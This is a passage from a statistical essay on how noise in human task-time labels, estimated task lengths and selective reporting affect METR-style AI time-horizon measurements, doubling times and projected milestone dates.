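Model 2 cannot separate a task's difficulty from error in its human time. If a task labeled 20 minutes really takes two hours, most AI systems will fail it, and the task effect will make it look like an unusually hard 20-minute task. An analyst would need repeated baselines to estimate how much of the scatter comes from each cause.

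### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Human time predicts difficulty well over the suite as a whole, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. Nguyen and Fithian judge how well it predicts difficulty by comparing f with a line on which length explains exactly half of the variation in difficulty.

Noisy labels could have flattened this part of the curve, but probably not enough to explain a fitted slope close to zero. If the tasks in that range formed a separate suite with lengths spread evenly on a log scale, the reliability ratio would be about 0.8 with four timed attempts per label and 0.5 with one. The noise would then reduce the slope by between a fifth and a half.

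How people spend their time on short tasks may explain more of it. Reading instructions and submitting took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, so two tasks labeled ten minutes could contain 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work. This is only a guess, but METR could check it by using the recordings to subtract the reading time.

In a flat region, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the measured horizon. For Model 1, the horizon h satisfies f(log₂ h) = α/β, so a small change in ability moves the horizon by

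change in log₂ h = (change in α)/(β × slope of f)

If f had a slope of 0.2 in the flat stretch and 1 elsewhere, a gain in ability that lengthened the horizon by 25% elsewhere would triple it in the flat stretch. An error in estimating α would also shift the log of the horizon five times as much there as elsewhere.

The horizons of the GPT-4 generation therefore change most. Six AI systems had METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all the curves nearly coincide. The systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of every length, though the ratio between their horizons would normally suggest a large difference.

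### Testing the curves on unseen task families

A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. Keeping families whole stops a model from doing well because it was fitted to a nearly identical task.

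Two of their scores, the logarithmic penalty that METR uses in its own fits and the Brier score, rate the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. Two more rate the time horizons directly, at 50% and at 80%. For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. With these weights, the total is lowest on average when the horizon is set at the task length where the chance of success falls to 80%.

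Each score can weight every task equally, weight every family equally, or use METR's compromise between the two, which gives 12 comparisons. Models 1 and 2 both had better average scores than the shared slope on all 12, and the shared slope had done better than METR's standard curve. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The comparison is usually too noisy to show a difference for a single AI system, so the evidence for Models 1 and 2 comes from pooling the systems.

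METR had already tried flexible curves in its March note, and they did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI system. Their own curve has the same shape for all 26 systems, so every system's results help determine that shape.

### What this does to the trend

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their models do not use release dates, so the trend appears only when they plot the finished estimates against time. They also plotted each system's ability, α, after rescaling it to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The rescaling guarantees that they agree on overall level and spread, but it could not have removed a difference in the shape of the trend.

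METR's straight-line horizon works well as a measure of ability across the whole suite, even where it gives the wrong task length. A forecaster can take the steady trend as evidence of steadily rising ability, but the claim that a particular 2023 model could do half of all four-minute tasks is less secure.

The flat stretch has little effect on the long-run doubling time. GPT-2's horizon was far below it and current models' horizons are far above it. The systems inside it come from the middle of the period, where a point has little influence on the slope of a fitted line. The flat stretch affects a trend that starts in 2023 more, because those systems are at its beginning. GPT-4's horizon on METR's current suite was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's, 29 months later, was 214 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 148 days. If GPT-4's true horizon were twice as long, the doubling time would be 178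 days, and if it were half as long, 126 days.

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length, by contrast, acts like Berkson error. If it is the same at every length, it shortens all the 80% horizons equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR leaves this variation out. But METR fits its curve to the results on easy and hard tasks together, so the variation has already flattened the curve, and Barry's corrections for label noise mostly raised the 80% horizons. Moss agrees that the variation shifts the horizons without changing the doubling time, and estimates that it moves his timelines by no more than about a year. He warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treats human times as exact.

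In some fields, human time predicts model success so poorly that a time horizon means almost nothing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At that slope, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with about 1.8 on METR's original suite. The 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of only five minutes. METR found a similarly weak relationship between human time and model success in video understanding. Kwa also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should reflect how many hours an engineer needs.

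The same problem could appear in METR's own field as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship f should continue past 30 hours, where the current suite ends. If ability kept improving at its usual pace, time horizons would grow much faster if f flattened again and would seem to stall if it became steeper. Checks that assume a straight line would not reveal either change.

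## Task lengths estimated by annotators, workers or an AI

Most benchmarks have no timed human attempts, so researchers who want to relate AI performance to human time have to estimate how long the tasks take. They can ask annotators who read the tasks, workers who do similar tasks in their jobs, or an AI model. All three make large errors, but whether the errors change with task length matters more to a forecaster than how large they are.

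### Annotators' estimates on SWE-bench Verified

To check their main result, Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Annotators had sorted the problems into four groups by how long they estimated a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues labeled each problem with the geometric mean of its group's limits, which was 3.9 minutes for the group under 15 minutes, 30 minutes for 15 minutes to an hour, two hours for one to four hours, and eight hours for anything longer.

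Using published results for six models, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days they had found for 2024 models on their own tasks. The horizons of the weakest models differ most between the two sets of tasks:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
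| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' labels are too short for the easiest problems. They had baseliners attempt four problems from the group labelled under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the label for that group. Two problems from the group labelled one to four hours took an average of 132 minutes, close to the label of 120.

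If every label were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but here only the short labels are far off. A typical problem in the longer group takes 31 times as long as one in the shortest group according to the labels (4.9 doublings), but only four times as long according to the baselines (two doublings). When a model progresses from the shortest group to the longer one, the labels therefore overstate its progress by almost three doublings.

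In Zhao's formula, b is the slope of log true time against log label, which here is 2.0/4.9, or about 0.4. Dividing 70 days by 0.4 gives about 170 days, so the error in the labels is more than enough to explain the whole difference. The horizons in the table give a similar figure. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified, a ratio of 0.44.

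Four timed problems are too few to determine the size of the correction. Their geometric mean has a standard error of a factor of 1.7, so the true value for the shortest group could easily be 19 minutes or 56 minutes. Those values give doubling times of about 125 and 280 days. The published results may also have come from different scaffolds, which would add differences between models unrelated to task length.

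An error of a fixed number of minutes inflates short task times by a larger factor than long ones. If a newcomer needs 30 extra minutes to find their way around the code, whatever the task, a four-minute fix takes 34 minutes, more than eight times as long, but a two-hour fix takes two and a half hours. METR's attempts to fix issues in its own code fit this pattern. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81, a factor of 16. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, a factor of less than six. The extra time was 76 minutes for the first issue and 93 for the second.

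The annotators also estimated times for engineers who already know the code, while METR's baselines time people new to it. A four-minute label may therefore be correct for an engineer who knows the code, and the horizon measured in that engineer's time did grow faster in 2024 than the one measured in newcomers' time. If newcomers need a roughly fixed amount of extra time, the two doubling times should converge once horizons reach many hours, because an extra half hour hardly matters on a twelve-hour task. The study did not time engineers who knew the code on the SWE-bench Verified problems, so it is unclear how accurate the annotators' estimates were for such engineers.

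METR warns that trends on benchmarks with assumed task lengths are also fairly sensitive to those assumptions. One benchmark in its comparison of domains imitates the AIME, a three-hour American mathematics contest with 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then raised the time estimates for questions that people often get wrong. The estimated success rates run from 98% on the easiest question to 10% on the hardest. If the correction divides each time by the success rate, the longest estimate is about 49 times the shortest, a range of 5.6 doublings. Assuming a factor of ten instead of five would make that 6.6 doublings and shorten the estimated doubling time from about 3 months to 2.5.

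### Workers' reports and a nearly flat curve

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 wrote examples of 6,648 tasks, and 41 AI models answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated five answers to the same example on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 or higher means a manager would accept the answer without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

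The survey produced 60,845 ratings, and 60% of the answers passed. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to them, with the length of the task in powers of ten:

log-odds of passing = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

At a 60% pass rate, AI is only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task ten times as long. When the researchers fitted the data from Kwa and colleagues, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep. They conclude that AI is improving on short and long tasks together, rather than moving abruptly from failure to success at one task length after another.

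The two slopes may differ by more than a factor of four. METR estimates that single models on its own suite have an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per factor of ten. The −1.08 is probably flatter because it pools weak and strong models in one curve, although most of the curves were about as flat when Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately.

A slope of −0.27 per factor of ten is only 0.08 per doubling. That is far below METR's cut-off of 0.25, so METR would probably not calculate a time horizon from this survey at all. Mertens and colleagues do report a doubling time of 2.7 months, but they prefer to track the pass rate on tasks of a fixed length. Their preference makes sense because

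doubling time = log₁₀ 2 × (slope ÷ yearly gain in log-odds)

For the leading models, the slope is 0.308 and the yearly gain is 0.411, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. If the true slope were 1.08, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. Noise in the length estimates would flatten the slope and make progress in task length look faster, but it would barely change the gain in the pass rate.

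### Could noisy reports explain the flat curve?

Mertens and colleagues ran simulations to find how much noise would flatten METR's slope to theirs. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, multiplied the workers' reported times by random errors, refitted the curve, and repeated this 1,000 times at each level of noise. The slope reached −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. They consider an error that large implausible and conclude that noise is unlikely to explain the difference, though it may have flattened their curve somewhat.

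The simulation treats the reported times as true and adds errors to them. But if workers misjudge how long tasks take, the reported times already contain errors and are more spread out than the true times. Much less noise is then enough to flatten the curve.

A tenth of the reported times are at or below half an hour, and a tenth are at or above 25 hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a log scale, their standard deviation is about 1.53 in natural logs, a variance of 2.33. Flattening a slope of −1.08 to −0.27 takes a reliability ratio of 0.25, so three-quarters of that variance would have to be noise. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 1.32, and the median error would be a factor of 2.4 instead of 5.5. The same arithmetic gives a factor of 5.9 for the set-up that Mertens and colleagues simulated, close to their 5.5.

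A median error of 2.4 is not far above what METR measured for its own researchers' estimates. The next table shows what slope the survey would have found without the noise:

| Noise in the reported times | Median error | Reliability ratio | Slope without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in one timed attempt (0.78) | 1.7 times | 0.74 | −0.37 |
| As in a METR researcher's estimate (1.05) | 2.0 times | 0.53 | −0.51 |
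| Enough to explain the whole gap (1.32) | 2.4 times | 0.25 | −1.08 |

Noise as large as that in METR's estimates would explain about 30% of the gap. To explain all of it, noise would have to account for three-quarters of the variance in the time estimates, and 80% of the tasks would truly take between one and seven hours. That range is surprisingly narrow for tasks that include writing three restaurant bills, which one worker estimated at five minutes, and designing a nine-month leadership programme, which another estimated at a week. It is more plausible than these examples suggest, because in both cases the AI only had to write an answer of up to 700 words. The workers may have reported the time for the whole job while rating a much smaller task.

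The simulation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to whether the AI succeeded. Most workers reported the time after reading the answers, and a good answer might make a task look quick. Successes would then get shorter time labels and failures longer ones, which would make the curve steeper, so the true slope would be even flatter than −0.27. The effect seems small, since the slope was −0.262 with times reported before workers saw the answers and −0.270 with times reported afterwards.

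Errors could also depend on the length of the task, in which case multiplying each task's time by a random factor is the wrong model. If workers guess too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, the labels are too close together and the fitted slope is too steep. If they exaggerate the differences between tasks, the slope is too flat. Mertens and colleagues did not time anyone on the tasks, so there is no way to tell from the survey which happened.

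Noise in the ratings also flattens the curve of pass rate against task length. The size of the effect depends on how often workers misjudge whether an answer passes, though Mertens and colleagues think it is unlikely to bias their results much. If workers accept 15% of bad answers and reject 15% of good ones, the recorded pass rate is 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is the true pass rate, so it falls only 70% as fast as the true rate as tasks get longer. With the noise in a METR researcher's estimate of task length added, a true slope of about −0.75 would be measured as −0.27.

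The 15% is a made-up figure, and one result in the survey suggests that carelessness matters little. Careless workers should have given noisier ratings and times, which would have flattened their curve, but the slope was −0.272 for workers who failed one of the four attention checks and −0.267 for those who passed them all. Honest disagreement about what a manager would accept could still be common in both groups.

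The gap probably comes partly from noise and partly from the work itself. An AI that writes a project plan never has to make the plan work, but one mistake can fail a METR task, and a longer task gives the AI more chances to make one. The type of occupation does not explain the gap, since the slope was −0.29 in computer and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's tasks.

### Asking an AI model how long a task takes

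An AI model can estimate thousands of task lengths cheaply. Anthropic tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could estimate the lengths of 1,000 software jobs from JIRA, a program in which teams log their work. Developers had estimated each job beforehand and recorded the time it took. Claude was given only each job's title and description. On a log scale, its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the recorded times, while the developers' estimates correlated at 0.67. Giving Claude ten examples with their recorded times raised its correlation only to 0.48.

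Anthropic also found that Claude overestimated how long short jobs take and underestimated long ones. An estimator with little information should guess closer to the middle in this way. If the estimates are calibrated as a result, their error is Berkson error, which leaves the 50% horizon and the doubling time correct.

The correlation does not show whether estimates are calibrated. The slope b depends on how spread out they are:

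b = correlation × (spread of log true times ÷ spread of log estimates)

With a correlation of 0.46, Claude's estimates would be calibrated if their spread were 46% of the spread of the true times. If the two spreads were equal, b would be 0.46 and the measured doubling time would be less than half the true one. If the estimates' spread were only 30% of that of the true times, b would be 1.5 and the measured doubling time would be 50% too long.

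An analyst who has recorded times for some of the tasks can correct this with regression calibration, after which b is 1 for tasks like those. But the correction relies on a fitted value of b, and any error in that value carries straight through to the doubling time. This table shows the 95% margin on b:

| Tasks with both an estimate and a time | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
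| 34 | ±68% | ±24% |
| 100 | ±39% | ±14% |
| 1,000 | ±12% | ±4% |

With Claude's accuracy and 1,000 recorded times, calibration alone would add about 25 days of uncertainty to a 207-day doubling time. The analyst can include this uncertainty in the final interval by drawing a new calibration line for each bootstrap sample.

Weak estimates can distort measured horizons even after calibration. In the invented suite, estimates with a correlation of 0.46 would leave true lengths scattered around the labels with a standard deviation of 1.8. The four-hour model would keep its 50% horizon, but its measured 80% horizon would fall from 60 minutes to about 32.

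The higher correlation in the table comes from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). An AI judge read records of programming sessions and estimated how long the work would take without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR staff, with a correlation of 0.83. The researcher notes that this is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but the developers' estimates were checked against recorded times, while the judge's were checked against other estimates. People and AI models could agree closely even if both allow too little time for debugging.

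### Working backwards from the models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer task lengths without reading the tasks at all. They collected passes and failures from several benchmarks and fitted a model from educational testing, called item response theory:

probability of success = σ(a(θ − d))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A straight line fitted to METR's 170 tasks converts difficulty into the log of human time and explains 81% of the variation. The line gives an estimated human time for any task that enough models have tried. With this method, time horizons are estimated to double about every six months.

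This line has human time on its vertical axis, so random errors in METR's labels add scatter without flattening it, but errors that grow with task length still change its slope. If METR's longest labels are too long, the inferred times for hard tasks elsewhere will be too long too. The straight line also does not capture the range between 2 and 30 minutes where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time.

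The six-month result depends on METR's human times, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent validation of METR's trend. Their argument for a straight line assumes that ability and time horizons grow steadily. Because a task gets a long time estimate when AI models fail it, the inferred times cannot show whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

They report that their inferred times agree well with the annotators' groups on SWE-bench Verified. In METR's timing, however, newcomers took about half an hour on problems in the shortest group, so inferred times based on METR's labels should often be too long for that group. Close agreement in that group would be a reason to doubt either the conversion or the four timed problems.

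### How much timing each study has

The studies differ most in how many of their labels someone has compared with a measured time:

| Source of the lengths | Tasks with a measured time | Main question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, in Kwa and colleagues | 6 | How much the labels stretch the trend |
| Workers, in Mertens and colleagues | None | How much of the flat slope is noise |
| Claude, in Anthropic's test | 1,000 | Whether the errors are similar outside software |
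| AI judge, in METR's test | None | Whether people and AI share a bias |
| Models' results, in Liu and colleagues | 148 | Whether METR's long labels are right |

Timing one worker on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks would answer much of the question about the MIT survey. Even with the noise in a single attempt, the standard error of b would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish 0.25, at which noise explains the whole gap with METR, from 0.5, at which it explains less than a third. If the reported times are right on average, the timing would take about 1,000 hours, less than half the hours METR spent on its original baselines.

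## From noisy measurements to a projected milestone date

With D for the doubling time, H₀ for the present time horizon and H* for the threshold, the formula for the milestone date becomes

milestone date = now + D × log₂(H*/H₀)

where "now" is the release date of the model that supplies H₀. Take D as 4 months, H₀ as the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and H* as a working month of 167 hours. The threshold is 13.9 times the present horizon, or 3.8 doublings. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the milestone falls about 15 months later, in May 2027.

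METR's correction for label noise cut the 12-hour estimate by 36%. Starting from the lower figure adds 0.64 doublings, which delays the projected milestone by 2.6 months. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A doubling time 10% longer would delay the milestone by 1.5 months.

A threshold of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 7.4 doublings away. The lower starting horizon still delays the projected date by 2.6 months, but the longer doubling time now delays it by 3 months.

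### Level errors and slope errors

An error in the starting horizon delays every milestone by the same amount, however far away it is. The delay is D times the number of doublings in the error, so it is shorter when the trend is faster:

| Horizon overstated by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if D is 4 months | Delay if D is 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 (the 36% cut) | 0.64 | 2.6 months | 4.4 months |
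| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 45 months |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* likewise argues that, on METR's original trend, measurements off by a factor of ten would change the arrival time by only about two years.

An error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling still to come, so distinguishing it from a level error matters when someone claims that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. The technology writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with records from inside AI companies in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. By his figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. If the factor of 41 is a level error, correcting it delays the projected date by 5.4 doublings,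 or 21 months at 4 months each.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Getting from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which is 37 months if the workplace horizon doubles every 4 months and 74 months if it doubles every 8. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a growth rate. At 4 months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled only once in that time, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide that.

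### How uncertain the date is

Write k for the number of doublings still to come, log₂(H*/H₀). The wait is then T = D × k. If D is too long by a small amount d, and the log of the starting horizon is too high by h doublings, the estimated wait is off by about

k × d − D × h

Squaring this and averaging over the possible errors gives the approximate variance of the date:

variance of T ≈ k²s_D² + D²s_h² − 2kDc

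Here s_D is the standard error of the doubling time, s_h is the standard error of the starting horizon in doublings, and c is the covariance of the two errors.

METR's intervals for single models are often a factor of two in each direction, so s_h is about 0.5. For the doubling time since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10%. With a 4-month doubling time, s_D is then 0.4 months. If c is zero, the formula gives:

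| Threshold | Wait | Error from starting horizon | Error from doubling time | Standard error of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 7 months | 2.0 months | 0.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 15 months | 2.0 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 30 months | 2.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 57 months | 2.0 months | 5.7 months | 6.1 months |

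Errors in measuring today's models and in estimating the slope contribute equally to the error in the projected date at five doublings, or 384 hours. For nearer thresholds, a forecaster gains more from measuring today's models better than from estimating the slope better, and the reverse is true for farther thresholds.

Starting the projection from Opus 4.6 gives a less precise date than the table shows. Its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings wide, which makes s_h about 0.9. The standard error for the working-month threshold rises from 2.5 months to 4, and the 95% margin grows to about 8 months on either side.

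The covariance is probably not zero either. A lucky score for the newest model raises H₀. It also makes the trend line steeper and D shorter, because that model sits at the end of the trend. Both errors bring the date forward. Since c is negative, the last term adds to the variance. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, the standard error in the working-month row would be 3.1 months instead of 2.5. A forecaster can weaken this correlation by starting from the height of the fitted line, which averages over many models, instead of the latest model's own score.

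### Noisy horizons and exact release dates

Random error in task lengths flattens a success curve, but the trend has release dates on its horizontal axis, and developers announce those to the day. The noisy quantity, the log of the horizon, is on the vertical axis:

log₂ horizon = a + b × date + e

where b is the growth rate in doublings per month and e is random error. The errors are unrelated to the dates, so on average they add nothing to the covariance of date and log horizon, and they cannot affect the variance of the dates. The slope therefore comes out right on average, however noisy the horizons are. What the noise does is make any single estimate of it less certain:

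standard error of b = σ/(√n × spread of release dates)

Here σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, in doublings, and n is the number of models. If eleven models are released three months apart, their release dates have a spread of 9.5 months. If σ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.016 doublings per month, or 6% of the growth rate for a 4-month doubling time. If the models came out over 10 months instead of 30, the standard error would be three times as large.

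Better measurement can remove only part of σ, because models released in the same month differ in true ability. If measurement error made up a quarter of σ², perfect measurement would shrink the standard error of the slope by only 13%.

OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 or some versions of GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the original models' release dates. Any difference between an original model and its substitute adds error to the measured horizon. This error also widens the uncertainty but doesn't necessarily flatten the trend.

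### Why the interval is lopsided

The true interval around a projected milestone date extends further on the late side, although the variance formula gives a symmetric margin. The wait is k/b, where k is the number of doublings remaining and b is the growth rate estimated by regression. If b is 0.25 doublings per month, give or take 0.1, the central estimate for 3.8 doublings is 15 months, with a range from 11 to 25 months.

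The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out an interval for ratios like this one. His method asks, for each future date, whether the threshold lies within the trend line's margin of error on that date. With t as the number of months from now, a date belongs in the 95% interval if

|k − bt| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_h² + t²s_b²)

The left side is the distance between the line and the threshold, in doublings. The right side is the margin of error, which widens with time because any error in the slope accumulates. This version assumes that the errors in the starting horizon and the slope are unrelated. For the working-month threshold, with s_h at 0.5, it gives:

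| Standard error of the growth rate | 95% interval for the wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 21 months |
| 25% | 9 to 31 months |
| 40% | 8 to 71 months |
| More than 51% | No upper limit |

At 10%, the symmetric formula is close enough, giving 10 to 20 months. At 25%, it gives 7 to 24 months and misses the last seven months of the interval. Above 51%, the margin of error grows faster than the line rises, so the data are compatible with no growth at all and the interval has no upper limit.

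Kwa faced nearly this situation with METR's data. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) examined the trend using only the better-protected tasks, and Kwa replied in a comment. Only 32 of the original 170 tasks were HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private. Using those 32 together with the one-step SWAA tasks and RE-Bench, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly 8 months. The date for a one-month horizon was close to the published one, but its error bars were much wider.

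He then dropped SWAA and RE-Bench too. His script would not run because the slope was sometimes negative. When he suppressed the errors and used the trend from 2024 to 2025, the 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. He called this consistent with the main result but "pretty uninformative".

Kwa attributed the loss of precision to two factors. Cutting 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. The private HCAST tasks are also all too hard for models before GPT-4, so without SWAA the trend covers two years instead of six, which widens the error on the slope another threefold. Together, the two factors make the error 6.9 times as wide. The interval to 2047 therefore shows how much the precision of the long-run trend depends on one-step tasks that are trivial for today's models, but it does not estimate the uncertainty in METR's full analysis.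 An early draft of the chart had the same problem, according to a METR researcher. It used only HCAST and a few models released within six months of each other, and its forecast for one year ahead ran from 30 minutes to 2 years. METR built SWAA largely to fix this.

### Errors shared by every model on the same tasks

The formula for the slope's standard error treats each model's error as independent, but models tested on one suite share much of their error, and adding models does not reduce the shared part. If fifty models are tested on an easy suite, the fitted trend will be very precise, but the whole line will be shifted from its true position.

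The critics who wrote *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objected that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet is plainly the stronger model. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. He thought the real fix was a better way to present the uncertainty. The arithmetic supports him if enough of the error is shared. When two models each have a standard error of s and a share r of the error variance is common to both, the standard error of the difference is

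s × √(2(1 − r))

If two estimates each have a standard error s of 0.5 doublings and share no error, a gap of one doubling between them is 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance. If they share three-quarters of their error variance, the same gap is 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

Errors shared across models change the slope when they affect weak and strong models differently, as METR's change of task suite did. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, the shorter doubling time brings the projected date of a one-month horizon 4 months closer and that of a one-year horizon 8 months closer. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89, though none of the models had changed.

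To carry shared errors through to a date, a forecaster should draw one artificial suite, refit every model to it, fit the trend, read off the date, and repeat. Drawing a separate suite for each model would treat the shared error as independent, which would overstate the uncertainty in the trend's slope and understate the uncertainty in its height. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes resampling each model separately, which works for the interval around one model's horizon but would not be enough for a date.

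### Trends through record-holders

Forecasters usually care about the best model available, so they often fit the trend only to models that set a record when they came out. A noisy score is more likely to set a record if its error favours the model. The chosen scores are therefore too high on average, even if the individual measurements are unbiased.

Suppose several equally good models compete for each record. Only the independent part of their errors biases the record upward, because a shared error shifts all their scores together. If a model's standard error is 0.5 doublings and three-quarters of the variance is shared, the independent part has a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings. The best of three scores will then be about 0.2 doublings too high on average, and the best of five about 0.3. At 4 months per doubling, this makes the projected date about a month too early. The bias is smaller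 when one model is actually better than the others.

This bias makes growth look faster only if it increases over time. It probably has, because more developers now compete for each record than in 2023 and the newest horizons are the noisiest. If the independent error rose from 0.25 to 0.5 doublings and five models competed instead of three, the bias would grow from 0.2 to nearly 0.6 doublings. Over a 30-month trend with 7.5 doublings, that increase would make growth look about 5% faster than it is.

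Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether such choices affect its conclusions. It prepared each set of scores in four ways:

- record-holders at release
- numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records

The second list helps with selection bias because a model gets onto it by name rather than by score. The last one keeps frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four lists. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's horizons, so lucky record-holders probably do not explain the speed-up.

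METR's retesting involves a similar selection. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and one reason for leaving a model out was that it was far from the frontier at release. A model with an old score that was low by chance is therefore more likely to be missing from the new trend.

### Horizons predicted from other noisy scores

METR takes time to test a new model, and some models have horizons too long for its task suite to measure, so forecasters predict horizons from other benchmarks. They combine many scores into one index of ability, fit a line that predicts the log of METR's horizons from the index, and use the line to estimate the new model's horizon. Because the index is itself an estimate and is on the horizontal axis, its random errors flatten the line.

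In February 2026 a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum did this for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. He extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to rate benchmarks and AI models together, and related it to eight models METR had measured. His Twitter followers expected 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The index gave a much higher estimate, largely because of the model's very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles rated as the hardest benchmark in the index. Only four scores were available for Opus 4.6 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and he suspected that the developers had published the results that suited them. He guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

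Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. When the forecaster added them, the index's difficulty estimate fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-bench Pro. This moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, though neither model had any new results. METR later measured time horizons in the opposite order, about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and under 6 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to settle how far apart they are.

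When a model has few scores, its place on the index depends heavily on the index's difficulty estimate for each benchmark, and those estimates depend on every other model in the data. Regression can allow for a noisy index if the new model's score is about as noisy as the scores used to fit the line. A score based on four selected results is much noisier, so the line gives it too much weight.

A larger set of scores helps, but the choice of benchmarks still matters. Barry, who tried to remove label noise from METR's horizons, used an index that Anthropic computes from its own evaluations and publishes as a chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in the log of METR's 50% horizons. It put Claude Opus 4.7 at 18.8 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 40.3. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it based the index on 11 evaluations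 instead of 25. Barry redid the calculation in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* and got:

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon, first index | Predicted 50% horizon, revised index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 hours |
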